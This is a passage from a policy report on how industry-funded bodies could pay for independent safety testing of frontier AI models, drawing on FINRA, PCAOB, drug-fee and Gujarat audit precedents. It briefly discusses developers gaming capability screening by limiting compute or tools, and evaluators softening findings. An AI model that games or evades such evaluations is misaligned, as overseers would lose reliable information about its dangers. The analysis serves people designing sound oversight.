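Dividing the bill by revenue removes that temptation but creates the opposite one. D, with 5% of the revenue, pays only $500,000 towards a new $10 million test, so it has every reason to describe any test it wants as essential. A, which pays half the cost of every new test, has reason to call most of them a waste.

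A body can reduce these problems by relying on things it can check. It might require the cyber range for every model that scores above a certain level on a short screening test, much as Hassabis would use benchmarks to identify frontier models. The score would still depend on how many tokens the model was allowed to use. UK AISI found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated length of cyber task that leading models could handle from about 2 hours to 14. A developer that ran its own screening with a low limit could truthfully report a low score, so the body would have to set the limit or do the screening itself.

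A government or a foundation could also pay the missing $8 million for the cyber range, and the three developers could then report honestly without any loss of testing. But the rule protects the outside funder only against developers that act alone. Suppose A and C agree that A will claim a value of $20 million and C a value of $14 million. A's payment drops from $10 million to $4 million, B and C pay nothing, and the funder's contribution rises from $8 million to $26 million. SAFA's founders already discuss testing with one another regularly, so a funder would have to take the risk of collusion seriously.

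## Fee schedules, reduced fees and exemptions

Industry-funded bodies usually charge members by something they can look up, such as revenue, market value or the number of products, rather than by asking what a service is worth to them. They accept that the shares will be only roughly fair. In the *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US financial markets, FINRA said its members differ so much in size and business that it could not set fees to match the cost of regulating each one. FINRA has decades of practice, and its reasoning is an argument for using rough measures instead of the Shapley value.

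| Body | What the fee depends on | Rate or total | Who pays little or nothing | Who makes up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA (US brokers) | Revenue, registered staff, trading | $1,089 million in regulatory fees, 2026 budget | Firms with revenue up to $1 million pay a flat $1,200 on it | Larger firms, and reserves in a bad year |
| PCAOB (US auditors) | Market value of listed companies, capital of brokers | $306 million, 2026 | Listed companies worth $75 million or less | The other companies, in proportion to value |
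| PDUFA (US drug review) | Each application, plus each approved product every year | About $4.7 million and $442,000, fiscal 2026 | Small companies, on their first application | Other applicants |
| International Accord (garment factories) | Volume of clothing bought, on a sliding scale | At most $500,000 a year per brand under the original 2013 agreement | Small buyers | Larger buyers, up to the maximum |

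### How the bills are worked out

FINRA gets no taxpayer money. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects $1,623 million in revenue for 2026, two thirds of it from three regulatory fees. These fees depend on a firm's revenue, its number of registered brokers and supervisors, and its trading volume, because each drives a different part of FINRA's costs. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as licensing exams and arbitration. FINRA sets these charges to cover the service and contribute to its general costs. A testing body could set a fee per test in the same way.

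The revenue fee has seven bands, and each rate applies only to the revenue inside its band. In 2026 a firm pays $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue, 0.1827% on the next $24 million, 0.3909% on the next $25 million and 0.0779% on the next $50 million. It pays 0.0549% on revenue between $100 million and $5 billion, 0.0597% on revenue between $5 billion and $25 billion, and 0.1286% on anything above that.

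| Annual revenue | Revenue fee, 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,200 | 0.12% |
| $25 million | $45,048 | 0.18% |
| $50 million | $142,773 | 0.29% |
| $100 million | $181,723 | 0.18% |
| $5 billion | $2.9 million | 0.06% |
| $30 billion | $21.2 million | 0.07% |

Large firms pay far more in dollars, but a firm with $50 million in revenue pays about five times as large a share of its revenue as a firm with $5 billion. Anyone who copies this schedule to protect small AI companies would have to change the middle bands. The overall fee level looks manageable for the leading developers. Four companies with $30 billion in revenue each would pay a total of about $85 million, close to the $90 million budget of developers A, B, C and D.

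FINRA also guards against a sudden fall in members' revenue by charging each firm the higher of this year's calculation and a three-year average. Firms with revenue of $25 million or less pay on the latest year alone. The fee per staff member falls slightly as a firm adds staff. Before the 2026 increases, it ranged from $210 for each of the first five people to $190 for each person from the twenty-sixth onward, according to FINRA's *Section 1 — Member Regulatory Fees*.

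Fees tied to activity are hard to forecast. FINRA expected its trading fee to bring in $438.6 million in 2026, but trading was so heavy that it set the fee to zero for October to December, giving up about $160 million. It also froze its 2026 rates until the end of 2028 (Gayed, 2026, *FINRA Just Made Trading Fees Vanish for Q4*). In March it had already returned $100 million of the previous year's fees. Each firm received the $1,200 minimum plus a share of the remaining money in proportion to the other fees it had paid (Investment Executive, *Brokers to get US$100-million rebate*). An AI body that charged members for each token their models produce would probably see bigger swings in revenue.

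In a bad year FINRA can draw on reserves, which came originally from its sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange. It tries to keep them at a year's spending or more. SAFA has no comparable asset to sell, so to start with the same reserve, A to D would have to contribute $180 million in the first year instead of $90 million. A's bill under the Shapley value would rise from $30 million to $60 million. Building the reserve over five years would add only $6 million a year to A's bill, but the reserve would still be well short of its target if a large member left in year two. FINRA leaves fines out of its budget, so it doesn't depend on them to pay its staff.

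The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. Congress made the companies and brokers that need audits, rather than the auditors, pay most of the board's costs through a support fee. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the fee cannot exceed the board's budgeted expenses, and the SEC must approve both the fee and the budget. For 2026, listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. The board divides the companies' portion by market value, so a company with 1% of the paying companies' total value pays 1% of that portion.

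If a SAFA's only job were to accredit auditors, it could charge developers in the same way. Market value would be a poor measure, though, because most of Google's comes from businesses other than AI models, and a private company's is known only from the price investors paid in its latest funding round. The PCAOB's fee is also compulsory, and a company that doesn't pay it faces legal action. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, describes the fee as working like a tax. Even so, Congress could abolish the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to do so and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate left that out of the final law. The SEC approved the board's current budget in January 2026.

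Drug companies have paid for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. In fiscal 2026, an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million, and one that needed no new clinical data cost half as much. Companies also paid about $442,000 a year for each approved product. The agency aims to collect 80% of the money from annual fees and 20% from applications, so that its income doesn't fall sharply when few companies apply.

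The same split would reduce much of the problem with the per-model fee described earlier, under which the four developers paid $9 million for each of ten models. If annual fees covered 80% of the $90 million, each submission would cost $1.8 million. A developer that cancelled two submissions would then cause a shortfall of $3.6 million rather than $18 million, and it would save much less by skipping a test.

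The International Accord on factory safety is closer to SAFA in one respect, because clothing brands join it voluntarily. Its predecessor, the Bangladesh Accord, was set up in 2013 after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Each brand paid according to how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh relative to the others, up to $500,000 a year. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that the present Accord still uses a sliding scale and that the fee also depends on how many brands have signed. A new signatory therefore helps to pay for inspections that the others already need, which gives existing members a reason to recruit. The maximum makes joining less alarming for a very large buyer, but smaller brands have to cover the shortfall.

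MLCommons, a consortium that runs widely used AI benchmarks, relies on membership dues, which are easy to administer and provide a steady income. Dues suit a body whose members all use roughly the same thing, such as a published benchmark, much better than one that runs classified tests for two of its members.

Kalkar and colleagues would combine parts of these schedules for AI. They propose a sliding-scale evaluation fee but give no rates. The fee would depend on the expected workload for a family of models, major changes to a model, the access evaluators need and the complexity of the assessment. They would also write the rules for refunds, unused balances and insolvency in advance.

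### Excused from paying, or from testing

An exemption can cover the payment, the tests or both, and a reason that justifies one often doesn't justify the other. The drug-fee waiver covers only the payment: a company with fewer than 500 employees, counting its affiliates, pays nothing for its first application, but the agency reviews the drug as it would any other. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would excuse them from the assessment. Developers will usually care more about being excused from the tests, since the 30-day review in the earlier example could cost $150 million in sales, fifteen times D's whole fee.

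Small size is a reason for a lower fee because it reflects what a company can afford, but it gives little indication of whether the company's models need testing. Size also depends on the measure used. Investors valued the AI start-up Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product on sale. It would have owed $1,200 under FINRA's revenue-based fee, but a fee based on market value, like the PCAOB's, would have put it among the larger payers. For AI companies, spending on computing is probably a better guide to ability to pay than revenue or market value, though developers guard that figure closely.

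Developers of models below the frontier have a stronger case for exemption, because there is less for the tests to find. They shouldn't have to pay for a cyber range that their models are too weak to use. A screening test for every model would identify those below the frontier at a small fraction of the cost of a full evaluation. The body could pay for the screening out of its general fees, so that a university with a modest model isn't charged.

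Kalkar and colleagues would decide who needs independent verification partly by how a model is used. Under their approach, the same model might need an evaluation if it screens job applicants but not if it drafts emails, and a developer's own testing is sometimes enough. This works well for a hospital or bank that knows how it will use the model. But a general-purpose model has no settled use before release, so a pre-deployment body has to judge it by its capabilities.

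A developer that gives its model away has no sales revenue from it to pay a fee. But once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. The case for testing a frontier model before releasing it this way is therefore at least as strong as for one that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. Waiving the fee seems reasonable for a nonprofit, but less so for a large company that releases a model to attract customers to its cloud service, even if the model itself earns no revenue.

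Academic work usually qualifies for reduced fees or exemptions on two grounds, since most university models are small and their makers have little money. A separate academic exemption would therefore add little, and it would give companies a reason to release models through university partners. If a university built a frontier model, the body could test it free of charge. Academics also help by designing tests, and a pooled fund could count that work as a contribution, as it might count a developer's engineering time.

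The hardest case is a model close to one the body has already tested. Repeating every test on a minor update wastes money, but a few days of extra training can remove a model's refusals or teach it to use new tools. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to reassess each updated version rather than carry findings over automatically. A body could still limit the reassessment to a short set of tests and run the full set only if the scores have changed. The half-price drug application is a precedent for charging less when an application needs less new evidence. The developer should still pay its annual share of the common costs, though, because those costs include the tests its update relies on.

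### Who pays for an excused member

Suppose A, B, C and D use the Shapley value and the body excuses D from payment. D's $10 million was its quarter of the $40 million basic suite. The other three now split that suite three ways and pay $13.3 million each for it instead of $10 million, so their total bills become:

- A: $33.3 million
- B: $33.3 million
- C: $23.3 million

The others would pay the same if D had never joined, because the basic suite would still cost $40 million. Exempting D therefore costs them the $10 million they hoped to collect from it, plus the computing and staff time for its own tests. In return, D's model gets tested. The exemption is a good bargain for everyone if D would otherwise stay out, but if D would have joined and paid, it only saves D $10 million at the others' expense.

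A body rarely knows which of these is true. It could charge D only the cost of D's own test runs, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, so that the others lose nothing by letting it in. It could also defer the fee until D's revenue passes a certain level. That would help if D is short of cash, but D would have to record the debt, and would never pay it if the company failed.

If C is also exempt, the fee for A and B rises to $45 million each, which is still half of what the tests would cost either of them alone. But neither is required to buy these tests, and $45 million looks expensive compared with the $1 million audit that would satisfy the White House accord.

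Outside funding could cover the shortfall. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. If a government paid only for the developers excused from fees, its bill would be small and fairly predictable. In the example, $10 million a year would cover D's share and keep the other developers' fees at their original level.

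### How exemptions fail

A threshold can punish a company for growing. Suppose the body excuses any developer with revenue below $500 million and charges D the full $10 million above that. A developer with $499 million of revenue could earn another $1 million and end up $9 million worse off. FINRA's bands avoid this, since a firm that earns one more dollar pays a higher rate only on that dollar. The body could also phase the charge in. If R is D's revenue in millions of dollars, then between $500 million and $1 billion it might pay, in millions,

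x = 10 × (R − 500) / 500

At $600 million D would pay $2 million, and each extra dollar of revenue would cost it two cents in fees.

Some exemption thresholds create a jump in fees that is too small to matter. The PCAOB charges nothing to a company worth $75 million, and a company just above that line would owe about $350 if all the paying companies were worth $60 trillion together. The jump at the 500-employee threshold for drug fees is much larger, at $4.7 million.

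Tests are harder to phase in, because a model either goes through the biology evaluation or it doesn't. A developer just above the threshold has a strong reason to delay its best model's score, hold back some computing power during the screening, or leave out tools that would make the model more capable. The body can weaken this incentive by setting several thresholds, each of which adds one test instead of all of them. It could also fully test a few randomly chosen models below the threshold at its own expense.

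Splitting a company can also lower its bill. Under FINRA's 2026 rates, a firm with $50 million of revenue owes $142,773, but two separate firms with $25 million each would owe a total of $90,096. The $52,677 saved would barely cover the legal fees. For an AI developer, the savings could run to millions, and a new subsidiary might also escape the tests. FINRA's ownership rule, described in *Assessments and Fees for New Members, Resigning Members and Successor Organizations*, addresses the reverse problem by keeping members under the same ownership from paying twice for staff they share. The drug-fee waiver, which counts affiliates' employees, is a better model for AI. A body could consider the whole corporate group when deciding whether a developer is small, then base the fee only on the group's AI revenue. That would prevent a small subsidiary of a very rich company from paying nothing.

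A more serious failure is an exemption that lets a dangerous model through because its maker is small. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese start-up Moonshot, came close to the best OpenAI and Anthropic models much sooner than many had expected. Many suspected that Moonshot had used distillation, training its model on a stronger model's answers. Whether or not it did, distillation makes revenue and computing budgets worse guides to what a model can do. Hassabis's threshold avoids this problem because it measures the model itself.

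Another weakness of his threshold is that the standards body itself would set it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes. The leading labs would pay for that body, and they could gain by setting the threshold low. In the example, A, B and C would save $10 million between them if D had to pay, and D would also have to spare engineers and perhaps delay a release. The leading labs could instead set the threshold high enough to exempt their own cheaper models, which may be the ones most people use.

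Even honest members would have to choose between a fixed line and one that moves with the best models. If the line were 90% of the top score, few developers would ever have to pay, but a model that needed testing this year might be exempt next year, although it could give a terrorist just as much help with a biological weapon. A fixed line would keep covering such models, but it would also bring in more and smaller developers every year, until the body was testing a large part of the industry. For biology and cyber tests the fixed line seems right, since the danger doesn't shrink when a competitor builds something better. The body would then need a generous fee waiver, because many of the developers it tested would have little money.

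### Cohere's objection

On 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but the dispute, according to a passage quoted by The Straits Times, is over who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect. Others in the industry also fear that cooperation among the largest companies will push out smaller rivals, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

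Fees scaled to size may protect small firms, and FINRA's record gives some support for this. Gayed reports that the third of FINRA members that pay the most in trading fees account for about 98% of the total, the middle third for 1.9% and the bottom third for 0.1%. When FINRA raised its rates for 2026, it left the $1,200 charge for the smallest firms unchanged. An AI testing body could go further and charge the smallest firms nothing.

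The reply is weaker for a mid-sized company. Under FINRA's revenue fee, a firm with $250 million of revenue owes about $264,000, or 0.11%, a higher rate than a firm with $30 billion pays. Fees are also only part of the burden. A small developer may have to take two of its ten safety engineers off other work for a month to help the evaluators, while Google would barely notice. And a 30-day delay hurts most when a company has one product and is running out of money. To protect such a company, a fund would have to pay for some of the company's staff time and put its models at the front of the queue.

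Scaled fees also make the body depend more on its largest members. With shares proportional to revenue, A pays half of the $90 million budget and D a twentieth. The body would then find it hard to ignore A's complaints about a test. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it, and that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low. Equal shares would cut A's portion to a quarter but raise D's bill from $4.5 million to $22.5 million.

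Gomez mainly objected to who writes the rules, and a discount would not change that. Even if Cohere paid nothing, the three largest labs could still choose a benchmark that their own models happen to do well on, or require a security arrangement that only a company with its own data centres can afford. The reply about fees would be more convincing if smaller developers, including those too small to pay, helped to set the threshold and approve the tests.

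## Who collects the money and who chooses the evaluator

A developer that owes $1 million for an evaluation can pay an evaluator it has chosen, or it can pay a fund that chooses one. The cost is the same, but an evaluator chosen by the developer knows that the developer can hire someone else next time. The party that pays doesn't have to be the one that chooses. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the firm always pays, but the authority can appoint the expert itself.

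### The conflict in the developer-pays model

An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for another contract, and developers that want to launch on time have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. This can bias the results without either side lying, because the evaluator decides how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work on a task, and whether a partly useful answer about a pathogen counts as dangerous. An evaluator that wants to keep the client can settle each of these questions in the developer's favour without noticing a pattern.

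Credit ratings are the usual warning against letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that built securities out of mortgages paid rating agencies to grade them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency would go to another that would give it. Investors relied on these grades until the housing market collapsed and the top-rated securities lost their value.

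There is also statistical evidence of bias. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two 2011 studies of rating agencies. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its more business-minded ratings team, and that the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

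An auditor of frontier AI companies has even fewer possible clients than a rating agency. If its only possible clients are the six signatories of the White House accord, losing one removes a sixth of its market. Accenture can better afford to lose an audit, but it may hope to sell the same developer other services. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling their clients certain other services.

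Evaluators funded by donations, such as METR, avoid the financial conflict but still depend on developers for access to their next models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can put pressure on evaluators to avoid or soften awkward findings. A pooled fund would have the same problem unless its members also had to give access to whichever evaluator it sent.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from a field experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure its air and water pollution.

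The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

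In 2009 and 2010, the researchers left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
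- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the more accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly at the plants where the pool paid them, so better auditors joining the trial can't explain the improvement.

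The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The state regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just above the limit.

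AI evaluators have no such regulator behind them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what the testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The Gujarat results support her view, since honest audits changed little at plants that faced only mild penalties.

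The trial introduced the four changes together, so it can't show what the central pool achieved on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe. Checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. Auditors' pollution readings at the treatment plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began.

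Adding inspections worked less well. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report on the project for policymakers, Duflo and colleagues describe a parallel experiment that doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution.

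Most AI capability tests could be checked the same way, with a second evaluator rerunning a random fifth of them on the same version of the model. Deception tests are harder to check because two competent people can read a model's reasoning and disagree about whether it meant to mislead anyone. A bonus for matching the checker might then reward evaluators for guessing the checker's opinion.

The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that checkers and auditors might eventually have colluded. The researchers raised the pool's money from outside sources, so the trial did not test whether a fund stays independent when the audited companies pay for it.

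### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose such a fund for AI. Congress or a state legislature would require companies to pay fees in advance, and the fund could take legal action against those that didn't. The evaluators would be independent verification organisations (IVOs), which an oversight body would license for particular kinds of work. A separately governed fund administrator, housed within that body, would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern it. A publicly accountable authority would approve its budget and fees, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year.

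The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the evaluations themselves.
- **The protected reserve** pays for repeat tests and for responses to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** makes grants for reusable tests, training and better ways of giving evaluators access.
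- **Public reporting** pays for summaries of the findings across companies.
- **Administration and oversight** covers security, financial audits, appeals and the management of assignments.

Kalkar and colleagues don't suggest amounts for these accounts. The reserve matters most for independence because it would pay for the kind of repeat testing that kept the Gujarat auditors honest. If the fund could move that money to core verification whenever a busy year stretched the budget, repeat testing would probably be cut first.

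Suppose developer A is about to finish a model with strong hacking skills. The administrator publishes a request for proposals, and qualified evaluators bid with a test plan and a price. A committee whose members serve fixed terms first rejects any plan with weak methods, staffing or security, then compares the remaining bids on price. If several evaluators qualify, the committee can choose by competition or take them in turn. Developer A can comment on the technical requirements but has no vote. It can challenge the committee's choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

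The fund would then pay in stages, for instance when the evaluator has collected its data, when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and when it submits the final assessment. The fund would pay only if certified staff did the work and the evaluator followed its plan or justified any changes. Payment would not depend on whether A's model passed, and the evaluator would not earn more for finding more faults. Kalkar and colleagues would keep the findings from the fund administrator so that the findings can't influence who gets the next contract. The oversight body would see them and review the quality of the work.

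The Gujarat trial paid auditors directly for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues instead rely on quality reviews that affect an evaluator's future assignments and, in serious cases, its licence. The fund could add an accuracy bonus for tests with clear right answers, because it would reward a correct pass as much as a correct fail.

The proposal also goes further than its main American precedent, the PCAOB, whose compulsory fees pay only for overseeing auditors. Companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. When Congress created the board in 2002, three former SEC chairmen favored requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but even that did not pass. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. A law that stopped AI companies from choosing their own evaluators would therefore be unusual, and companies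 would probably fight it harder than a fee.

SAFA could copy much of the design without a law by having its members sign contracts to pay in advance and accept the evaluator the committee sends. But the contracts would bind only the companies that sign, and a developer worried about what a strict evaluator might find has the best reason not to sign.

### Keeping industry money away from the standards

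A developer that helps decide what counts as a pass can influence its result even if it doesn't choose the evaluator. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), a proposal the Council on Foreign Relations published in July, therefore divides the money by function. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

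Nguyen and colleagues propose that only money from outside the industry should pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, and could lend technical staff. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, which specialises in civil rights. These institutions would coordinate existing evaluators in government, universities and nonprofits.

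SAFA, as planned, would do the opposite, with three AI companies paying a body to write standards for AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues also want the organisations that write the rules to be separate from those that apply them, but they put less emphasis on who pays the rule-writers, and they would use company fees to fund grants for shared methods.

Separating the money looks affordable. A budget like CAISI's $10 million a year would cover much of the cost of writing standards, and Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for the expensive items, such as cyber ranges and secure buildings.

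Some work is hard to classify as either infrastructure or standard-setting. Someone who writes 600 questions about dangerous chemistry is building infrastructure, but is also deciding which knowledge counts as dangerous. If companies pay for the question bank, they may influence the standard without changing the document that sets it. To prevent this, public money would have to cover at least choosing the topics and setting the passing score.

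Neutral donors are also scarce. The AI Safety Fund's philanthropic funders include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded. Anyone drafting a strict ban on industry money would have to decide whether it covers personal fortunes made in the industry.

Nguyen and colleagues leave a large gap by not specifying who would pay the public-interest institutions for the evaluations, although they expect industry to be able to fund most of what is missing. If each developer paid RAND for its own evaluation, RAND would be a more respectable evaluator but would still have a conflict of interest. Their plan would work better if the payments went through something like Kalkar and colleagues' fund.

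### Insurers, customers and levies

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay evaluators, and hybrids of them. The payers would want accurate results for different reasons, and each arrangement has a weakness.

| Who pays | Reason to want an accurate result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They pay claims if an unsafe model causes harm | They lose nothing more once damage exceeds the policy limit |
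| Business customers | They suffer if a model fails in their hospital or bank | They have little stake in harm to outsiders |
| The industry, through a levy | Careful companies suffer when a careless one causes a scandal | Companies may all prefer mild tests |
| A regulator, through a pool it runs | Officials share the blame for a disaster | Politicians can cut the budget or put pressure on the officials |

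Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, because they gain more from an accurate assessment than from a satisfied client. The case for insurers is strong for ordinary accidents but weaker for disasters that cause far more damage than a policy covers, which are largely what joint testing is about. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million loses the same amount whether the model causes $500 million of damage or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish between the two. Some insurers have also sought permission to exclude AI risks from their policies altogether.

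Customers also have little incentive to fund some safety tests. A hospital will pay to learn how often a model misreads a scan, but it gains little from learning whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. It also can't arrange a test before release unless the developer gives the hospital's evaluator access to the model.

A levy could be very small. If four developers each had $30 billion in annual revenue, a 0.01% charge would raise $12 million a year. At METR's salaries, that would pay 35 to 60 research engineers, about as many people as METR and Apollo Research (an evaluator that specialises in deception) together employed at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of these arrangements, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

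### Three working precedents

The Health Effects Institute has the longest record. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers have jointly funded it since 1980, according to the EPA. The two sides typically contribute equal amounts, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*, which lists 24 vehicle and engine companies. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

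The institute has published findings that its sponsors could not have welcomed. In 2000, its reanalysis of Harvard's Six Cities study confirmed a link between air pollution and early death that industry groups had attacked. Joint funding helps because a carmaker that wanted to punish the institute would have to persuade many competitors to stop paying, and even then the institute would still receive half of its money. The arrangement has lasted more than 45 years, and HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists an EPA grant towards the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030.

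But the institute has an easier job than an AI testing body would. Its studies take years and cover pollution from the whole industry, and their results don't determine whether Ford can launch a particular car next month. A company has much more reason to pressure an evaluator that could delay its main product.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, shows the risk of relying on one funder. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) announced $130 million for a trust that would support the board for about six years. The trust approves the board's yearly budget and pays out the money. Meta later added $150 million, and neither sum can go back to Meta or pay for anything else, according to the Oversight Board. The trust also holds the board members' contracts, and Meta can't end one without the trustees' consent.

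These protections cover only money that Meta has already paid. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. By 2026 it had cut the funding significantly and told board members that it might stop after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Staff expected layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases. In May 2026 the board announced additional funding that would keep it running through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* puts the amount at $13 million, less than half of the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024.

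The board had sharply criticised Meta in April 2025 for ending its US fact-checking programme. Platformer attributes the cuts to shifting priorities and the cost of AI infrastructure, so they may be unrelated to the criticism. But a body can feel threatened even without retaliation, because its members know that the funder decides on the next top-up.

The obvious remedy is to put in enough money at the start, though the developers would still control access to their models. If a trust could safely spend 4% of its assets each year, it would need $2.25 billion to cover the $90 million annual budget of developers A to D permanently. Four companies with annual revenue of $30 billion each could raise that with just under 2% of one year's revenue. But if they withheld their models, the testing body would have money and nothing to test, much like an Oversight Board without cases.

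The AI Safety Fund raised money from more donors but made no provision for renewing its funding. Its donors include the four AI companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, was to manage the fund, advised by a committee of independent experts, AI company staff and experienced grantmakers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

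For the first round, in 2024, the fund approached researchers itself. It would support work only on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The next round was an open competition. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that in December 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants, including the evaluators Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. The average grant, a little over $450,000, would have paid for one of the cheaper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

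By then the fund's manager was no longer separate from its donors. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, took over the fund. The Forum says only that the December grantees were chosen through a "rigorous review process". It plans to spend what is left on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. The fund's initial money would have covered about six weeks of the $90 million testing programme.

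### Starvation and capture

Compulsory fees are the strongest protection against a funder that loses interest. However, they make the fund dependent on the legislature, and the House's vote to abolish the PCAOB shows that a fee set by law isn't permanent either. Combining half public and half private money, as the Health Effects Institute does, gives a fund some protection from both risks. Advance payments and a reserve would at least let it finish the evaluations it has begun.

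Capture is a harder problem, because under a pooled fund one committee assigns every company's evaluator. If the industry wins over that committee, it weakens all the tests at once. In the developer-pays model, a company that wants lenient testing has to find a lenient evaluator, and other companies' evaluators may stay strict.

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the make-up of a board can prevent this. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but critics worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire their own interests in the industry. Kalkar and colleagues exclude companies from the fund's governance entirely but let them comment on the requirements for each evaluation. Companies can still use those comments to influence which evaluator is chosen. If A persuades the committee that bidders need experience with A's own software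 tools, evaluators that have already worked for A gain an advantage.

Publishing each request for proposals, the companies' comments on it and the reasons for the award would make this easier to detect. The reserve would also help if someone other than the assignment committee decided which tests to repeat.

### Too few qualified evaluators

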